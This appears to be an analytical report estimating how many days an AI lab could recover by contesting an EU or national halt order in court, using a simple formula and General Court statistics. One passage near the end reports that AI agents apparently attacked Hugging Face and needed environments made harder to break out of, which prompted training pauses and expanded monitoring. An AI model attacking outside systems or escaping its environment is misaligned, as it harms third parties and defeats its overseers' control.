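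Unequal treatment helps an applicant when the measure itself draws an arbitrary line, as the Bavarian limit on shop size did, but much less when the authority has just started with one company. TikTok complained that its competitors faced no similar restrictions, but Mulcahy gave this no weight because the same law applied to all of them. A lab would need to show that the order exempts a competitor's model with the same dangerous ability, and even then the authority could respond by banning both models.

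A lab's best legal argument would probably be the division of powers under the AI Act. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. If a national authority banned a frontier model because its provider had broken those rules, the lab could argue that the authority had no power to act. A judge could decide that without examining the model. The authority would avoid the problem by relying on a different law, such as the GDPR or its police powers. A government with a majority in parliament can also create a new legal basis within days, as in the Dutch case.

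A short order is hard to suspend because the judge can expect it to end soon, but an order without an end date is easier to annul. The Bavarian court tolerated a rule it had found unlawful, since the rule had only six days left. TikTok in Ireland had the most favourable timing, because its order came with six months' notice and it could go to court before it had lost anything. A lab whose service is already offline has to ask the judge to change the status quo. An authority that wants its halt to be hard to suspend will therefore make it take effect at once and last a few weeks.

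## How many days could a lab win back?

The number of days a lab could win back depends on how long the halt lasts, how soon a judge rules and how likely the judge is to grant interim relief. A formula combines these into *expected days recovered*, the average number of days a lab would win back if it went through the same dispute many times.

### A simple model

The formula needs five numbers:

- **H** is the length of the halt in days.
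- **T1** is the day of the halt on which the judge makes a provisional order.
- **T2** is the day of the final interim order, in which the judge rules on the application for suspension.
- **p1** is the chance of a provisional order.
- **p2** is the chance of a suspension at T2.

A provisional order protects the lab from T1 until T2, or until the halt ends if that happens first. A suspension protects it from T2 until the halt ends. This gives:

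Expected days recovered = p1 × (the smaller of H and T2, minus T1) + p2 × (H minus T2)

If a bracketed expression is negative, it counts as zero. If the judge restores only part of the activity, the lab multiplies the result by the share restored.

The table uses invented values to show how the formula works: T1 = 10, T2 = 60, p1 = 5% and p2 = 15%. In a 90-day halt, a provisional order would cover 50 days and a suspension would cover the last 30. Five per cent of 50 is 2.5 and 15% of 30 is 4.5, for a total of 7 days.

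| Length of the halt | Days recovered with a provisional order only | With a suspension only | With both | Expected days recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.2 |
| 90 days | 50 | 30 | 80 | 7 |
| 540 days | 50 | 480 | 530 | 74.5 |

The 7 days is an average. In a 90-day halt, a lab would recover 30, 50 or 80 days, or none, and with these chances the probability of recovering none is at least 80%. A finance director should therefore plan for the full halt.

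The 540-day row covers an order issued until further notice that stays in force until judgment, since 18 months is close to the average length of a General Court case. An AI case could take longer. The Court of Justice of the European Union classes a challenge to a halt order as an "other direct action". Cases in that category that ended in a judgment in 2025 took 25.4 months on average, or 23.4 if the 404 similar pension cases count as one. A 23.4-month halt would raise the expected recovery to about 100 days.

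A T2 of 60 days is somewhat optimistic, because the median in the General Court cases described earlier was about 85 days. With T2 = 85, the expected recovery falls by more than a third for the 90-day halt, from 7 days to 4.5, but by only about 3% for the 540-day halt, from 74.5 days to 72.

Partial relief can be worth asking for even though it restores less. Suppose a lab facing a 90-day halt asks only for the harmless uses of its model, which bring in 60% of its European sales. This narrower request is worth as much to the lab as a full one if it raises the chance of a suspension from 15% to about 31%. Given how cautious judges are about public safety, an increase of that size seems achievable in some cases.

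### How often do applicants succeed?

The General Court's annual statistics are a better basis for p2 than an invented 15%. They cover every application for interim measures that the court closed.

| Year | Closed | Granted | Dismissed | Ended without a ruling | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 37 | 4 | 27 | 6 | 11% |
| 2023 | 40 | 6 | 30 | 4 | 15% |
| 2024 | 42 | 3 | 34 | 5 | 7% |
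| 2025 | 39 | 1 | 28 | 10 | 3% |
| Total | 158 | 14 | 119 | 25 | 9% |

*The availability of interim measures before the General Court* noted more flexible case law in August 2023. The share of applications granted has fallen since then, but the numbers are too small to prove that judges became stricter.

*Interim Relief Before the EU Courts*, an older study, is more encouraging. It reports that the President of the General Court granted about 20% of applications in competition cases between mid-1999 and January 2013, and it calls the common belief that applicants never win "unduly pessimistic".

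Neither rate fits a safety ban well. Of the ten applications that the General Court granted from 2023 to 2025, four concerned sanctions, two competition, two public procurement and one access to documents. The tenth, from Amazon, concerned digital regulation, but Amazon lost its suspension on appeal. It was the only application in that field that the Court of Justice of the European Union counted as closed in 2023. The General Court dismissed all four such applications in the next two years.

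Public health cases seem closest to a safety ban, and applicants have fared worse in them. From 2023 to 2025, the court granted none of the 21 applications for interim relief it closed in such cases. It dismissed 19, and two ended without a ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union also recorded six dismissals among the seven health applications closed in 2022.

But some health cases are not about a dangerous product. In *Biogen Netherlands BV v European Commission* (2022), Biogen asked the General Court to suspend the marketing authorisation of a competitor's drug. The President refused because he saw no urgency. A lab under a ban, by contrast, would be trying to get its own product back on the market.

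Such applications could still have a small chance of success, despite nineteen dismissals in a row. If each had an independent 15% chance, a run like that would happen slightly less than once in 20 times. With a 5% chance, it would happen more than a third of the time. The record is therefore compatible with a success rate of about 5%, while 15% is near the upper end of the plausible range.

No similar count exists for provisional orders. Rodriguez and Garcia do Fôjo write that the courts grant relief before hearing the other side only "exceptionally". An ordinary sales ban also lacks the irreversible deadline that helped Facebook, so 5% for p1 is probably too high.

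The next table puts these rates into the formula. The last row is a guess for a large lab whose model the Commission has banned because of a specific danger.

| Basis for p2 | p1 | p2 | Expected recovery, 90-day halt | Expected recovery, 540-day halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 15% | 7 days | 74.5 days |
| All applications, 2022 to 2025 | 5% | 9% | 5.2 days | 45 days |
| Competition cases, 1999 to 2013 | 5% | 20% | 8.5 days | 98.5 days |
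| Public health cases, 2023 to 2025 | 5% | 0% | 2.5 days | 2.5 days |
| Guess for a safety ban | 1% | 5% | 2 days | 24.5 days |

A well-funded lab might beat these rates because its lawyers would avoid the procedural mistakes that cause many applications to fail. It would also have a better chance against a ban over missing documents than against one over a pathogen. But even with better lawyers, a lab with billions in the bank has more trouble proving irreparable harm than most applicants do.

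The expedited procedure is not much easier to get. From 2022 to 2025 the General Court granted seven requests for it and refused 55, a success rate of 11%. If the procedure brings judgment forward from day 540 to day 240, and the lab has a 30% chance of winning the main action, the request is worth about 10 expected days (11% × 30% × 300). That is less than half of what a suspension request is worth under the guess for a safety ban, but requesting the expedited procedure costs little.

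### A national judge who rules within a week

French and Belgian judges have ruled on emergency measures within about a week, so they hardly need provisional orders. Without those orders, the formula simplifies to the chance of success × (H − the day of the ruling). The national cases in the previous section are too few and too varied to give a success rate, so the table still uses the invented 15%, with an assumed ruling on day 7.

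| Length of the halt | Days recovered if the national judge grants relief | Expected, national judge | Expected, General Court |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 90 days | 83 | 12.5 | 7 |
| 540 days | 533 | 80 | 74.5 |

Speed matters most in short halts. Suppose a lab has a 15% chance of success at the General Court. In a 90-day halt, a national judge who rules in a week would win back as many days on average with only an 8.4% chance of success. In a 540-day halt, the chance before the national judge would have to be almost as high as at the General Court.

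The lab cannot choose the faster court, and when a national court suspends a halt, it usually restores only that country's market. If France brings in a fifth of a lab's EU sales, regaining an expected 12.5 days there equals 2.5 days of sales across the EU.

In Ireland, by contrast, TikTok got a temporary stay after 9 days and a full stay after 170. At that pace, a 90-day halt would end long before the ruling on a full stay, so a lab could win back days only through the temporary stay.

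### What would change the result

The table shows how the invented example changes if one assumption changes at a time.

| Change | Expected recovery, 90-day halt | Expected recovery, 540-day halt |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 7 days | 74.5 days |
| Half of all suspensions fall on appeal after 180 days | 7 days | 52 days |
| The Commission issues a new order 14 days after a suspension | 4.6 days | 4.6 days |
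| The Commission withdraws the halt on day 45 | 1.8 days | 1.8 days |
| The lab files 20 days late | 4 days | 71.5 days |

Amazon, Vanbreda, AbbVie, InterMune and eight makers of slimming drugs all lost their suspensions on appeal, while Pilkington and PTC Therapeutics kept theirs. These are well-known cases rather than a fair sample, so the true rate of loss could be much lower than the half assumed here. The 180-day figure is roughly how long Amazon's suspension lasted, but an appeal can be faster. In *Alcogroup v Commission*, which concerned a refusal to suspend investigative measures, the appeal took 62 days from filing to ruling in 2015. If the Commission appealed immediately and won that quickly, the lab would have its model back on sale for only about two months.

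In a long halt, a new order from the Commission hurts the lab far more than a lost appeal, because it leaves the lab with 14 protected days instead of 480. The calculation assumes that the Commission always issues a new order and that the lab's next application fails. Whether the Commission could act that quickly depends on why it lost. If it had failed to hold a hearing, it could hold one within days, but switching from Article 5(3) to Article 93 would probably take longer.

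**Withdrawal.** The low figure for this row is misleading because it leaves out the days the lab regains through the withdrawal itself, which restores its market on day 45. The lawsuit may have helped bring about the withdrawal. In 2025 a quarter of the applications that the General Court closed ended without a ruling, and some of those applicants may have got what they wanted. In the Italian ChatGPT case, OpenAI reached a settlement and had its service back 29 days after the order. If the alternative had been a 90-day ban, the settlement would have saved it 61 days, compared with the 7 that the formula gives for going to court.

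A 20-day delay in filing pushes both T1 and T2 back by 20 days. This reduces the lab's expected recovery by 3 days, which is a small loss in a 540-day halt but almost half of the expected recovery in a 90-day halt. If the lab waited 72 days, as Facebook did, its expected recovery from a 90-day halt would fall to 0.4 days. The true loss may be larger, because delay also weakens the claim of urgency.

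### How long did the pauses of 2026 last?

No public authority has ordered a frontier lab to stop training, but labs paused some of their own work in the summer of 2026. Those pauses give a rough idea of how long a lab needs to fix a safety problem.

For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to make its research environments harder to break out of and to expand its monitoring. When it announced the pause on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

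According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run resumed on 28 August. If the company paused it on 20 July, when it found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, the delay was 39 days.

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model, followed a similar timetable. On 7 August OpenAI voluntarily slowed the model's development because of its cyber capabilities and reported the decision to the White House, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The first selected customers got access 27 days later, on 3 September. Anthropic disclosed at the end of August that it had paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for "several weeks".

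All the OpenAI pauses would have ended before a General Court ruling on day 60, so if a public authority had ordered them, only a provisional order could have shortened them. The expected recovery would have been 0.2 days for the two-week pause, about 0.9 days for Astra and about 1.5 days for the large run.

Voluntary pauses are an imperfect guide to how long a Commission halt would last. A Commission halt would probably last longer than a voluntary pause over the same fault, because a company can resume work as soon as its managers are satisfied, whereas the Commission would have to check the repair and might want outside tests first. The labs also paused research while keeping their products on sale, whereas the most likely Commission order would stop sales and let research continue.

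Still, some repairs probably take weeks rather than years. Fortune (2026) reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic blamed their reinforcement-learning environments for part of their agents' behaviour. A lab can rebuild those environments and add monitoring fairly quickly. If the Commission ties a ban to a repair of this kind, the lab may end the ban sooner by making the repair than by going to court. If the Commission objects to an ability that the model will always have, such as expertise in pathogens, the ban could last until judgment.

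Money is another reason a lab might prefer to make the repair. OpenAI said its new safeguards came at "great cost", but experts told Fortune that investigating the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million in computing. That is a small amount for a company with billions in revenue to spend on getting a product back on sale.

### What is a month worth?

A month matters more in AI than in most industries because the products improve quickly. The research organisation METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts its doubling time at roughly four months, and the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version in which the model must succeed 80%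 of the time.

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% a month. At that rate, the best models would go from handling ten-hour tasks to handling tasks of almost twelve hours in one month. Over the 60 days that a lab might wait for a ruling, the horizon would grow by about 40%.

That number is only a rough guide. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, which would make the monthly factor 1.26, whereas the older doubling time of about seven months gives only 1.10. METR later corrected its method, which lowered the results of some recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models have already reached that level. A model that can handle tasks that are 19% longer is not necessarily 19% more useful to a bank or a hospital.

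The factor's meaning also depends on the halt. If an authority stopped only one lab's training for a month, that lab could fall behind its competitors by a factor of up to 1.19. The real loss would probably be smaller, because the lab could use the time for evaluations, small experiments and planning, as OpenAI did. Labs evidently worry about such losses. Axios notes that in February 2026 Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause training if its models became too capable to control.

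Under a European sales ban, the lab's research would continue, so it would not fall behind by that factor, but its banned model would become outdated. The early days of a ban are therefore the most valuable, and the lab is least likely to win those back in court. By day 60, competitors may already be selling a noticeably better model than the one the judge allows back onto the market.

In the longest example, a suspension on day 60 recovers 480 days, but only 120 of them are useful if the lab would have replaced the model after 180 days anyway. The expected recovery then falls from 74.5 days to 20.5, or to 6.5 with the lower chances guessed for a safety ban. A lab could avoid some of that loss if the Commission let it sell the next model, but it would first have to convince the Commission that the new model did not share the old one's fault.
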